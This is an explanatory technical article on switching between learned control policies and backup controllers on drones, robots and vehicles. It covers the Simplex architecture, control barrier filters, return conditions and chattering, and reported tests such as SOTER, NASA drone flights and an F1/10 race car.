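# Switching between learned policies and backup controllers on real drones, robots and vehicles

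## How a backup controller takes over and gives control back

A learned policy is a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) or by imitating recorded behaviour. Engineers use such policies on drones, legged robots and cars because they can outperform hand-written controllers, but distrust them because nobody has proved them safe. A common compromise is to run a simpler controller alongside the policy, with a component that chooses many times a second which controller's command reaches the motors. This component leaves the policy in control while that is safe, switches to the simpler controller when it is not, and later switches back.

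The *Simplex architecture* consists of a *primary controller*, which is in control during normal operation, a simpler and more trusted *backup controller*, and a *monitor* that switches between them. Aviation engineers tend to use the wider term *run-time assurance*, which means keeping an unproved controller safe through checks during operation. A related method, the *safety filter*, leaves the primary controller in control but changes its commands, usually by as little as possible.

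The alternative would be to prove the policy itself safe. In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have done this for some neural networks, but that most are too complex for a rigorous guarantee. With checks during operation, engineers instead have to verify the monitor and perhaps the backup, and that work does not grow with the size of the policy or start again after each retraining. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor should add to existing confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it.

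A learned policy can fail because it produces bad outputs or because of problems in the computing system that runs it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list inputs unlike the training data and small malicious changes to an image among the causes of bad outputs. They also note that the software that runs neural networks is designed for good average speed, so commands occasionally arrive late. On a balancing machine, a late command can do as much harm as a wrong one. Their design therefore runs the policy and the backup under separate operating systems on one chip, so that a crash or an intrusion on the policy's side cannot spread to the backup.

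### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Lui Sha gave the idea its best-known statement in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which is about software in general and starts from budgets. Foo presents the model in a set of Purdue lecture slides on the article, which have the same title. In this model, the chance that a program works throughout its mission falls exponentially with its complexity and rises with the effort put into it. With the constants set to one, reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is complexity and E is effort.

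For example, a program of complexity 1 with 10 units of effort has a reliability of about 0.90. If three teams instead split the effort and each write the whole program, each version has a reliability of only 0.74, and a majority vote among them reaches 0.83, which is still worse than the single program. If 7 units go into the complex program and 3 into a simple one with a tenth of the complexity, their reliabilities are 0.87 and 0.97. With a perfect check that picks a working program whenever there is one, the pair fails only when both programs fail, so its reliability is about 0.996. The gain comes from the simple program and the check. According to Foo, Sha conceded that independent faults and perfect checks are hard to get in practice, and for physical machines the check is most of the difficulty.

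In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) imagines two sorting programs, a slow one with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The fast program runs first, under a guard that lets it reorder items but not add or delete any. A quick pass then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow one sorts the list. A motor command can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell from a single steering angle whether it is correct. Sha instead checks whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state that the simple controller can handle. If so, the command goes through with what he calls "the benefit of doubt".

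Flight control had arrived at this design in a different way. Sha's favourite example is the Boeing 777, a 1990s airliner with a sophisticated normal controller written for it and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Those laws had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. He counted them as a simple component because the technology was mature and reliable and engineers understood it well. He held that while the normal controller is flying the 777, the aircraft should stay within the limits in which the secondary controller is stable.

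The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s and early 2000s. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a slide deck from a programme funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, traces it to Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University. They were originally more concerned with new controllers than with unusual kinds of controller. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes a laboratory prototype in which a cart balances an upright rod. Developers could upload untested control software while the cart was running, and the backup kept the rod from falling if the new code controlled it badly. Other prototypes controlled an F-16 and a diving capsule in a water tank. Sha's article already mentioned neural networks as a possible complex controller. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring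 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still put a Simplex layer at the bottom of their scheme for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models, though the scheme is a research agenda, not a working system.

### Recoverable states

A Simplex monitor has to check whether the machine is in a *recoverable state*, meaning one from which the backup controller can still keep it safe. A monitor that waited until a safety rule was broken would switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is certain to. They therefore separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set in which the machine can also avoid breaking one later. Which states are recoverable depends on the backup. A car with better brakes has more of them, and so does a car whose backup can steer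 as well as brake.

At each check, the monitor reads the machine's state and the policy's command, and predicts where the machine would be one period later if it obeyed. If the predicted state is recoverable, meaning one from which the backup keeps the machine safe, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command to the motors instead. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe by induction, because each later state comes either from a command that passed the test or from the backup acting in a recoverable state.

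The test can work in two ways. Sha calculated the recoverable region in advance with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure that keeps falling while the backup is in control. For simple machines, its contours are ellipsoids in the space of positions and speeds, and a machine inside one stays inside under the backup. Engineers find the largest ellipsoid that fits within the machine's physical limits, and the system switches to the backup when the machine reaches its edge. The check takes very little computation during operation. But the method tends to be over-cautious because an ellipsoid fits badly into a space with corners, and the calculation may be infeasible for a machine with many moving parts.

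The other way is to simulate the backup at each check, running it forward from the predicted state for a few seconds to see whether the path stays clear and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane in a holding circle. Simulation copes better with complicated machines and changing surroundings, but small errors in the model distort the path more the longer the simulation runs. Some monitors allow for this by computing a *reachable set*, all the states the machine could be in within a given time, and switch to the backup if any of those states is unsafe.

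Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checking by simulation during operation can also replace the proof that the backup is safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is sound because the monitor always stores a complete escape path that has already passed the test, and the machine follows that path if the backup fails to find a new one. The backup can therefore be a powerful controller that is hard to verify, such as a neural network.

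These methods don't protect against faults that the monitor cannot detect. The guarantee holds only for the model, which a real machine does not match exactly. It also assumes that the sensors work, and Crenshaw acknowledges that the balancing prototype could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second, and a monitor checks it every 0.1 s. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, which is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m.

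A monitor that acted at exactly 1 m would be too late. The robot travels 0.2 m between checks, so it may cross the line just after one check and go undetected until the next. If the braking command then takes another period to reach the wheels, the robot travels a further 0.2 m, so the monitor must act at about 1.4 m. It could act later at lower speeds, since at 0.5 m/s the robot stops in about 6 cm. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on both position and speed. A fixed line at 1.4 m is safe at every speed the robot can reach, but stricter than necessary at most of them.

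The *return condition* is the rule for handing control back to the policy. If it reuses the takeover rule, so that the backup drives below 1.4 m from the wall and the policy drives above it, the robot can switch repeatedly between the two. Suppose the backup brakes and then reverses slowly away from the wall. Once the robot passes 1.4 m, control returns to the policy, which still commands it to drive forward. A check or two later the robot is at 1.39 m, and the backup takes over again and reverses to 1.41 m, where the policy regains control. The robot keeps moving back and forth around 1.4 m, changing controller as often as several times a second. Such rapid alternation between the primary controller's command and the safe one is called *chattering*. Hobbs and colleagues list motor wear, interruptions to other equipment and passenger discomfort among its effects, and Nesti and colleagues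 warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable.

A second, larger threshold prevents this rapid switching. For example, the backup could take over at 1.4 m but give control back only at 2 m. After each return, the robot can then travel 0.6 m before the backup takes over again, which takes about three quarters of a second from rest at 2 m/s². The backup then has to stop the robot and reverse it to 2 m, so one cycle lasts seconds instead of tenths of a second. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it for the same reason.

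The drawback is that the backup drives for longer, including between 1.4 m and 2 m, where the policy could have driven safely. The gap also doesn't change what the policy does next. If the policy's only plan leads through the wall, the robot will keep driving up to it and backing off indefinitely, slowly and without damage, but without making progress.

Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, and *latched* if it keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. That condition may be a larger distance, a fixed time under the backup, a particular posture, or a person's decision after looking at the machine. Someone has to choose it, and a proof that the backup will always take over in time doesn't show that control can safely go back. Rules with proofs for both switches came later and are rarer.

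### Changing the command instead of the controller

A safety filter avoids the all-or-nothing switch. It rests on a *control barrier function*, usually written *h*: a function of the machine's state that is zero or positive where the machine is safe and negative where it is not. The filter lets through only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* would change under the command and α is a positive number, the gain. Far from danger *h* is large, so the right-hand side is a large negative number and the machine may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted approach slows. At the edge, where *h* is zero, the condition forbids any further decrease, so *h* cannot become negative. For the function to qualify, every safe state must offer at least one command, within the power of the motors, that meets the condition.

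Many commands will usually pass, and the filter needs a way to choose among them. At each step it solves a small optimisation:

choose the command *u* that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's command. If the policy's command is already permitted, it goes through unchanged. For the many machines whose motion depends linearly on the command *u*, the condition for permitting a command is also linear in *u*, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve many times a second.

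In the same wall example, let the command be the robot's speed *v* and let *h* be its distance *d* from the wall. Driving forward reduces the distance at the rate *v*, so dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α·d. With a gain α of 1 per second, the robot's speed in metres per second can't exceed its distance from the wall in metres. If the policy requests 2 m/s, the filter leaves the request unchanged at 3 m from the wall but cuts it to 1.5 m/s at 1.5 m, the closest speed the condition allows. Ten checks later, the robot is about half a metre from the wall and moving at about half a metre per second, still slowing. The policy never hands over to another controller, and it can still steer the robot or turn it away from the wall.

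The example assumes that the robot reaches any commanded speed at once. With a gain of 1, the filter begins to act at 2 m and initially commands a deceleration of 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. A gain of 2 makes the filter interfere less, but it then begins to act at 1 m and initially commands 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. Even at full braking, the robot would need that entire metre to stop, leaving no margin for delay. A sounder choice is to include braking in *h*, for instance by defining it as the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, and to use acceleration as the command. The barrier then marks the edge of the recoverable states, so designing it involves the hard part of the Simplex architecture, which is knowing from which states the machine can still be saved.

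Hobbs and colleagues write that filters of this type change the command smoothly and so avoid chattering, but require more computing. With sampled measurements and real motors, however, filters on quadrotors have sometimes chattered.

### When an intervention is wrong

The *intervention rate* is either how often the safety layer overrides the primary controller or the share of time it does so. A monitor that switches rapidly back and forth for one second may log ten interventions, while one that keeps the backup in control for a minute logs only one. Filters add another ambiguity, because a low-gain filter may change the command by one per cent for much of a journey without anyone noticing. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording the size of the change as well as the time under override. A figure such as "5% intervention" is hard to interpret unless the measure is specified.

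A *false intervention* is one made when there was no danger, and a *missed detection* is a failure to intervene when there was. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, and the right balance depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, which should reopen too often rather than risk closing on somebody, with collision avoidance in a fighter aircraft, where an unneeded manoeuvre interrupts the mission.

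False interventions are harder to count than to define, because once the backup has braked, nobody sees what the policy would have done. The robot at 1.3 m, for example, may have been about to turn. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation, ask a human whether the takeover was needed, or test with a policy they know to be harmless, but these methods can give different rates for the same monitor.

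A *harmful intervention* is one that itself causes danger, injury or damage. An intervention can be harmful even when the danger it responds to is real, since hard braking for a wall can throw a passenger forward. The designers of Auto GCAS, the system that pulls US fighter aircraft out of dives towards the ground, ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions in their requirements. One requirement forbids automatic recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre would endanger both aircraft.

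In Auto GCAS the primary controller is a human pilot. A pilot can fill this role because the monitor checks the machine's state and the command, and neither its test nor its guarantee depends on what produced the command. Sha's example is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump must still be safe. The same applies to ordinary software that is too complex to check in full, such as an aircraft's flight guidance system.

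Automatic braking in cars, ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets and envelope protection in airliners (the software that keeps a pilot from stalling) are all relevant to what happens when a safety layer overrides a learned policy. Unlike laboratory robots, these systems have been in ordinary service for years, long enough for rare false and harmful interventions to turn up.

Lessons about bad sensors, badly placed thresholds and clumsy recoveries from systems that take over from human pilots should also apply to learned policies, because those faults lie in the safety layer. The intervention rates should not carry over, because a trained pilot seldom flies at the ground and learns from an unexpected takeover, whereas a fixed policy may send the machine back to the same threshold for as long as it runs.

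## A surveillance drone that switches in both directions

Early Simplex systems had careful rules for taking control from the primary controller but hardly any for returning it. In *SOTER* (2018), Desai, Ghosh and colleagues gave a rule for both switches and proved that a machine following it stays safe. SOTER is a programming framework for robots. An engineer writes the robot's software in SOTER's language and supplies a primary controller, a backup and a safety requirement, and the compiler generates the monitor. Desai and colleagues tested it on a 3DR Iris, a small commercial drone, and in long simulations.

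The drone had to patrol a model city, visiting one surveillance point after another without hitting anything or running out of battery. The houses and cars never moved, the drone had a map of them, and there was no wind. Desai and colleagues also assumed that the drone knew its own position and speed to within fixed bounds.

Most of the primary controllers were conventional third-party software, not learned policies. The PX4 autopilot, an open-source flight controller, flew the drone between waypoints chosen by a planner from the Open Motion Planning Library. Desai and colleagues planted bugs in the planner so that some of its routes ran through obstacles. PX4 flies for speed and, without any planted bugs, overshot at fast turns, sometimes into an obstacle. The team also tested a flight controller built from data. On a figure-of-eight course, it followed the loop closely on some runs and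 strayed dangerously on others. They present that test as a reason for having a monitor, and the results that follow are mainly evidence about switching between pieces of conventional software.

### The rule for each switch

The monitor runs at a fixed interval, the decision period, which Desai and colleagues write as Δ. At each check it does one of two things:

- If the primary is in control, the monitor computes the reachable set for the next two periods, allowing for any command that the primary could possibly send. If any of those states lies outside the safe set, the backup takes over.
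- If the backup is in control, the monitor checks whether the drone is inside a smaller region within the safe set, called the "safer" set. If it is, the primary takes over again.

The monitor doesn't predict what the primary will do. It considers every command the motors accept, so it would also work if somebody replaced the autopilot with a neural network. This makes it cautious, because it treats a drone flying harmlessly alongside a wall as in danger if a sharp turn could take it into the wall within two periods.

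The test looks two monitor periods ahead because one period can pass before the next check and up to another before the backup's first command. In Desai and colleagues' example program, the primary runs every 10 milliseconds, the backup every 60 and the monitor every 150, so the monitor looks 300 milliseconds ahead. A drone with a top speed of 5 m/s can cover 1.5 m in that time, and the backup needs additional room to stop.

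### Why the drone stays safe

The proof holds if the two controllers and the two sets meet four conditions:

- Both controllers run at least once in every period, and they send the same kind of command.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup keeps the drone in the safe set for as long as it is in control.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup eventually brings the drone into the safer set and holds it there for at least one period.
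- From anywhere in the safer set, no sequence of commands can take the drone out of the safe set within two periods.

The argument shows by induction over the checks that the drone is in the safe set while the backup is in control, and that while the primary is in control, no command can take the drone out of the safe set within one period.

If the backup keeps control at a check, the second condition preserves the statement. If the backup hands over, the drone is in the safer set, so it cannot leave the safe set for two periods under the primary, and the monitor checks again after one. If the primary keeps control, the drone has just passed the two-period test, so it will still have a full period of margin at the next check. If the backup takes over, the drone has failed the two-period test, but the statement was true a moment earlier, so the drone still has one period before it could leave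 the safe set. The backup runs within that period, and the second condition protects the drone from then on.

The third condition is there for performance and is not needed for safety. Without it, a backup could keep the drone just outside the safer set and never give control back.

The second condition is demanding because the safe set must contain only recoverable states. Desai and colleagues generated their flight backup with FaSTrack, an existing tool that designs controllers to follow a path within a known error. Checking the second and fourth conditions is outside the scope of their paper, so the guarantee depends on the tools and on their model of the drone.

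### How often the drone can change controller

The fourth condition also lets the primary run for at least one period after each return. The monitor does not check again during that period, and the condition makes the period safe whatever the primary does. With a period of 150 milliseconds, however, the drone could in principle switch from backup to primary and back about three times a second.

With a smaller safer set, the backup would carry the drone further from the obstacle before returning control, which would lengthen the turn. In their experiments, Desai and colleagues used the largest safer set that the fourth condition allows, which is every state from which no command can take the drone out of the safe set within two periods. Those are exactly the states that pass the takeover test, so control passes in both directions at the same boundary, like the single threshold in the example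 of the robot and the wall. Only the time between checks and any push the backup has given the drone separate one switch from the next. They report no measure of chattering.

A long decision period moves both boundaries away from the obstacles, so in a crowded workspace the slow backup may be in control over much of the map. A short period with a large safer set leaves the primary in control for longer but makes frequent switching more likely. Desai and colleagues leave the choice to the programmer. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version for the Robot Operating System, has a similar setting, which is how many of the drone's next waypoints the monitor checks. In simulation, the drone kept further from the walls when the monitor checked more of them.

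### Flight times and crashes

On a short course with four points, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the primary alone, which could collide with obstacles. It took 14 seconds with switching and 24 seconds with the backup alone, so switching took 40% longer than the primary and 42% less time than the backup. Desai and colleagues do not make clear whether they timed these runs in the simulator or on the real drone.

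They also ran the whole system in simulation for 104 hours, with the drone flying about 1,505 km between random points. A backup took control 109 times, about once an hour or once every 14 km. The primary controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time.

The short course was probably much harder on the primary than that. If the drone flew each stretch at the speed its controller managed alone, the backup must have covered more than a quarter of the course and been in control for about half of the 14 seconds. The estimate is rough because it ignores the braking and detours that come with a switch, but it is far above the 4% or less in the long simulation. How much a backup slows the machine depends heavily on how often the route brings it near the edge.

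The simulated drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor had switched correctly but the computer had not run the backup in time. Desai and colleagues describe the 109 takeovers as cases in which a backup avoided a potential failure, which suggests that the 109 don't include the crashes, but they do not say so. If the crashes are included, 31% of takeovers ended in a crash. If not, there were 143 takeovers and 24% ended in a crash.

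These crashes do not contradict the proof. Its first condition requires the backup to run at least once in every period, but Desai and colleagues started their programs with the timers of an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee this. Their testing tool probably would not have found the problem, because it tried only orders of events in which every program roughly kept to its schedule. They believe that a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, would prevent the crashes, but they had not tried one.

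Desai and colleagues report no matching run of the long simulation without the backup, so we can't tell how many crashes the backup prevented. They also did not count false interventions. The switching rule should produce a good many, because it reacts to any command the primary could give next rather than to what the primary is doing.

Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues at the University of Kansas had already built a drone to deal with the timing problem. In *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016), they put the backup and the monitor on an Arduino, a cheap 80 MHz processor with no operating system. The complex controller ran on a separate board with four fast processor cores, a graphics chip and Linux. Programs on such boards compete for shared memory, and the group cites a measurement in which this competition made a program run more than 21 times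 slower. Because the backup runs on the Arduino, programs on the fast board can't delay it.

Their monitor switched to the backup when the complex controller crashed, lost its connection, answered late or sent a value that was not a number, and then restarted the fast board. In a test with the real electronics connected to a simulated aircraft, they killed the complex controller in mid-flight and the backup kept the aircraft flying. But the monitor could not recognise an unsafe state, so it would have relayed a command to fly into a building if the command arrived on time. SOTER's monitor would have stopped that command but could not reliably run the backup on time, so a drone needs both checks.

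### Waiting for the battery

SOTER's battery monitor applies the same rule to battery charge. The drone is safe as long as it has charge left. At each check, the monitor subtracts the most charge that any command could use in two periods from the current charge. If the result is less than the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches, the backup takes over and lands the drone. Control returns to the primary only when the charge is above 85%.

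The backup can meet the return condition for obstacles by flying a few metres. It cannot recharge the battery in flight, so the drone has to land and stay on the ground until it is charged. In practice this is a latched takeover that ends the mission. Chattering is impossible because the two battery thresholds are far apart and the charge cannot rise from one to the other in the air. The third condition, that the backup always eventually reaches the safer set, holds here only if charging counts as part of the backup's job. In *SOTER on ROS* it does for two simulated wheeled robots, whose battery backup drives them to a charging station.

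Those robots also change the task when they return control to the primary. If a robot's plan would take it outside its permitted area, the backup drops that destination and the robot goes on to the next. This keeps the primary from repeating the same approach after every takeover, without changing the switching thresholds.

### Other rules for giving control back

The simplest alternative is never to return control automatically. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the original Simplex architecture switched a controller off after one unrecoverable command and kept it off until a person turned it on again. This makes sense for the architecture's original purpose, testing newly uploaded control software, because a program with a known bug should not run again until somebody has looked at it. But a patrol drone that is still flying slowly under its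 backup controller an hour after the switch is not much use, even though it is safe.

Phan and colleagues, who worked with learned policies, propose two tests for returning control to the policy. The first simulates the policy for a number of steps and returns control if none of them would trigger the takeover test. The second requires the machine to be a set distance from the takeover boundary. They point out that SOTER's rule is more cautious than the simulation because it accounts for every possible command, while the simulation accounts only for those the policy would send. If the simulation is wrong, the takeover test still protects the machine, so the mistake causes an extra switch rather than an accident.

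They used the distance test on a simulated rover that had to reach a target between 12 round obstacles. The rover had a top speed of 0.8 m/s and could stop from that speed in 0.2 m. The backup took over when the nearest obstacle was closer than the current stopping distance plus 0.21 m (0.41 m at top speed), and it gave control back at 0.81 m. The rover needs at least five 0.1 s steps to cover the extra 0.4 m, which guarantees that no takeover follows for at least four steps. The backup braked to a halt, picked a safe direction at random and drove that way until it met the return condition, so the policy usually resumed from a new position and heading.

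Without retraining, the policy would have the same faults each time it regained control, so Phan and colleagues retrained it while the backup was driving. At each step the policy proposed a command, which the rover did not carry out. A simulation predicted where the command would have led, and the training algorithm gave the policy a large penalty if the resulting state was unrecoverable. The monitor's guarantee does not depend on the policy, so retraining does not affect it.

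The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. It was then in control for an average of 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds, longer than the policy's average run of about 14 seconds. Phan and colleagues compared the policy before and after retraining by running each version without a backup from the same 1,000 starting points. After retraining, 8 runs reached the takeover boundary, down from 100, and 970 reached the target, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 steps of retraining. However, the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the policy may partly have learned this particular field.

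Phan and colleagues' other example was a simulated artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only turn the pump off. The device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the monitor has to act well before the patient's blood sugar gets too low. They deliberately undertrained the policy, and it needed the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

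They also found that a policy can fail to learn from its mistakes when a backup corrects them during training. In a simulated balancing task, they trained some policies with the backup replacing every unrecoverable command, and the policies learned only from the corrected commands. When tested without the backup, these policies sent an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Policies penalized for their own unrecoverable commands sent none.

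Switched-systems theory, the branch of control theory that deals with machines that change controller, offers a rule based on time. Two controllers that each keep a machine steady can make it unstable if they alternate fast enough, because every switch may increase the error as the new controller measures it. The remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, a period for which each controller must stay in control after a switch. Suppose the error measure shrinks as e^(−λt) while a controller is in control, and that a switch multiplies it by at most μ. After a stay of length τ it has changed by a factor of at most μ·e^(−λτ), which is less than 1 if

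τ > ln μ / λ

If a switch can double the error and the error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second, any dwell time above about 0.7 seconds is enough.

A safety monitor cannot use this rule unchanged, because it would be unable to intervene during the 0.7 seconds that the primary had to stay in control. The calculation also assumes that both controllers stabilize the machine, and nobody has proved that a learned policy does. A minimum stay for the backup is harmless apart from the time lost, since the backup is safe for as long as it runs. The primary can have a minimum stay only if it starts from a state where no command can do harm before the stay ends. SOTER's fourth condition ensures this for one period, and the rover's extra 0.4 m ensures it for four steps.

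*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, proves general rules for Simplex systems with and without a return, using software that checks every step of a proof. Systems with a return have one extra requirement, that the takeover test must not be triggered when the return test passes. A separate rule shows that the backup can bring the machine back to a state where the primary may take over. This is weaker than SOTER's third condition because it doesn't show that the backup always will.

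In one example, a drone meets an oncoming aircraft in a narrow corridor between buildings. The backup moves the drone sideways and returns control to the primary only when the other aircraft is behind the drone by more than the required separation. By then the danger has passed for good, so the primary cannot fly straight back into it. The proof also showed that the monitor must check at intervals shorter than √(2D/A), where *D* is the required separation and *A* is the sideways acceleration. For 10 m and 5 m/s², this limit is 2 seconds.

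Another example is a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular zone. The backup takes over when the aircraft leaves an inner circle and may give control back as soon as the aircraft re-enters it. The proof guarantees that the aircraft never leaves the zone, but a policy can still fly out of the inner circle repeatedly. Slagel and colleagues did not test any of these examples in flight.

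### NASA's flights with automatic manoeuvres

A NASA team has flown monitors of this kind on real drones. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 test flights between August 2021 and October 2023, most of them with a 13 kg, eight-rotor drone. The primary controller was again conventional, a commercial autopilot that ran the open-source ArduCopter software and followed fixed waypoints. In the first 61 flights, the monitor only recorded what it would have done, and in the other 54 it sent commands to the autopilot.

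The monitor ordered the drone to hover if it came within 50 feet (15 m) of a building, and to land immediately if satellite navigation failed or the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left. The monitor sent the drone to a chosen landing place if the pilot's radio link dropped out. It also estimated where the drone would fall if it went out of control, and ordered a landing if that spot was too crowded. The test range was empty, and the buildings and crowds existed only in software.

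When several alarms came at once, an immediate landing had the highest priority and a hover the lowest, so a flat battery took priority over a nearby building. *SOTER on ROS* uses the opposite order for its wheeled robots, with collisions first and the battery last. Both orders make sense because losing power makes a drone fall but only stops a wheeled robot.

*Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes nine of the spring 2023 flights individually. The monitor intervened four times in flight 97 and six times in flight 115, where the autopilot's own safeguard also acted once after a weak radio signal. The team designed the routes to run into hazards, so these counts don't indicate how often the monitor would intervene in ordinary flying. When it did intervene, it usually ordered the planned manoeuvre. It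 appears to have failed to intervene at least once, in flight 98, when the drone hovered over its last waypoint and did not land as the team expected.

The drone had no separate backup controller. The hover and the landings were modes of the monitored autopilot, so they would not have helped if the autopilot had failed. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full system would need an independent controller for that case.

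In the two flights the team describes in most detail, the pilot handled every return. After every intervention except the last in each flight, the pilot disconnected the monitor from the autopilot, moved the drone past the hazard and reconnected the monitor. After the last one, the pilot left the monitor disconnected until the drone had landed. The drone was not always clear by the monitor's test when the pilot reconnected the monitor. In flight 97, a second hover came within seconds of reconnection. Later in that flight, the pilot reconnected the monitor while the drone was above a dense virtual crowd with a landing order already pending, and the drone immediately began to descend. In flight 96, the pilot resumed the waypoints after one hover, and the drone hovered again. Phan and colleagues and Slagel and colleagues both forbid returning control while the takeover test is still triggered.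 That rule would have kept the drone out of waypoint flight until it had left the crowd behind.

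## A small race car whose monitor triggers too often

In tests with a small physical race car at Vanderbilt University, published in 2022, a Simplex monitor left learned policies in control only 9% to 26% of the time, and the backup controller drove the rest. The car never crashed in those tests. By comparison, SOTER's monitor let the primary controller fly for more than 96% of a long simulation.

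The car is an F1/10, a remote-controlled model one tenth the size of a real car that universities use for research and races. It carries a laser scanner, a stereo camera and a small computer. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compared three primary controllers. The first is a learned policy, a neural network that turns each camera image into a steering angle. It was trained in simulation to imitate a conventional program that follows the centre line of an empty track, so it saw no obstacles in training. The second is itself a conventional line-following program. The third steers towards the widest gap ahead, using a method that won an F1/10 competition in 2019. The primary controllers only steered, while a separate program held the speed at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m/s.

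The backup is a slower version of the gap-follower. It drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within 0.5 m.

### One second ahead in 25 milliseconds

The monitor runs 20 times a second. Each time, it computes the car's reachable set for the next second, assuming that the car holds the primary's command. If the set touches a wall, a traffic cone or the predicted path of another car, the backup takes over. The monitor assumes that other cars keep their current speed and direction.

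Musau and colleagues based the one-second horizon on how long the car took to stop from the speeds they tested. They allowed 25 milliseconds for the computation, half the time between checks. The monitor first represents the set of positions the car could reach as a chain of ten boxes. If time remains, it recomputes the set with steps half as long and twice as many boxes. The boxes always cover more ground than the car could reach, but shorter steps reduce the excess, so an overlap with a wall in the first pass may disappear in the second or third.

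SOTER's monitor accounts for any command the primary could send, but only over two short periods. The race car's monitor checks what would happen if one command were held for a full second, although the primary would send 20 commands in that time. A driver going round a bend turns the wheel and then straightens it, but the monitor predicts where the car would go if the wheel stayed turned.

Musau and colleagues first ran each primary controller in simulation without a backup, while the monitor only labelled its commands safe or unsafe. These runs give some idea of how often the monitor's alarms were false. With three cars on the track and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap-follower didn't crash in any of its ten runs, but the monitor labelled about 35% of its commands unsafe. Musau and colleagues explain that the gap-follower is designed to steer close to walls and other cars. The monitor also often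 made the opposite error. With two cars, obstacles and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the line-follower crashed in all five runs, although the monitor had labelled nearly 97% of its commands safe.

The return condition makes each false alarm more expensive. The primary gets control back only after its commands have passed the test 30 times in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds. In other words, the primary is in control only when the last 30 checks have all passed. If false alarms came at random on a share *p* of checks, the primary's share of control would be

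(1 − p)^30

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the primary would drive 74% of the time. That share would fall to 55% at a 2% rate and 21% at 5%. Real alarms come in clusters, at bends for example, and a cluster takes away less driving time than the same number of scattered alarms. Even so, with the rule that prevents chattering, a modest number of false alarms greatly reduces the primary's driving time.

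### What uncertainty costs

A reachable set can allow for errors in the car's model by using a range for each uncertain number instead of a single value. Musau and colleagues widened these ranges step by step in simulation and measured how much of the time the camera-based policy was in control. They did this with the car's exact position, which only a simulator can supply, and again with a position estimated from its sensors. They measured the set's size by adding up the areas of its boxes. Because the boxes overlap, only the growth in this total is meaningful.

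| Assumed model uncertainty | Policy in control, exact position | Size of set | Policy in control, estimated position | Size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.9 | 77% | 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 7.5 | 73% | 16 |
| 20% | 63% | 15 | 58% | 24 |
| 30% | 45% | 24 | 42% | 34 |
| 40% | 37% | 39 | 18% | 592 |
| 45% | 38% | 48 | 1.6% | 2,443 |

The sets grow for several reasons. If the car's predicted speed is 1 m/s but could be off by 20% either way, the car could be anywhere along a 40 cm stretch after one second. The model's errors also compound, because the car's steady speed is one uncertain number multiplied by a term that contains another. An uncertain heading spreads the possible positions sideways, and the spread widens as the car travels farther.

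The boxes themselves add to the overestimate. When the car turns, its possible positions form a slanted shape, and an upright box around that shape includes corners that the car cannot reach. Each box is computed from the whole previous box, including those corners, so the excess accumulates from step to step. This is called the *wrapping effect*.

The car has only an estimate of its position, which makes all of this worse from the start. Its software keeps many guesses about its position and heading, and Musau and colleagues started the set from all of them instead of their average. The set then spreads in a different direction from each guess.

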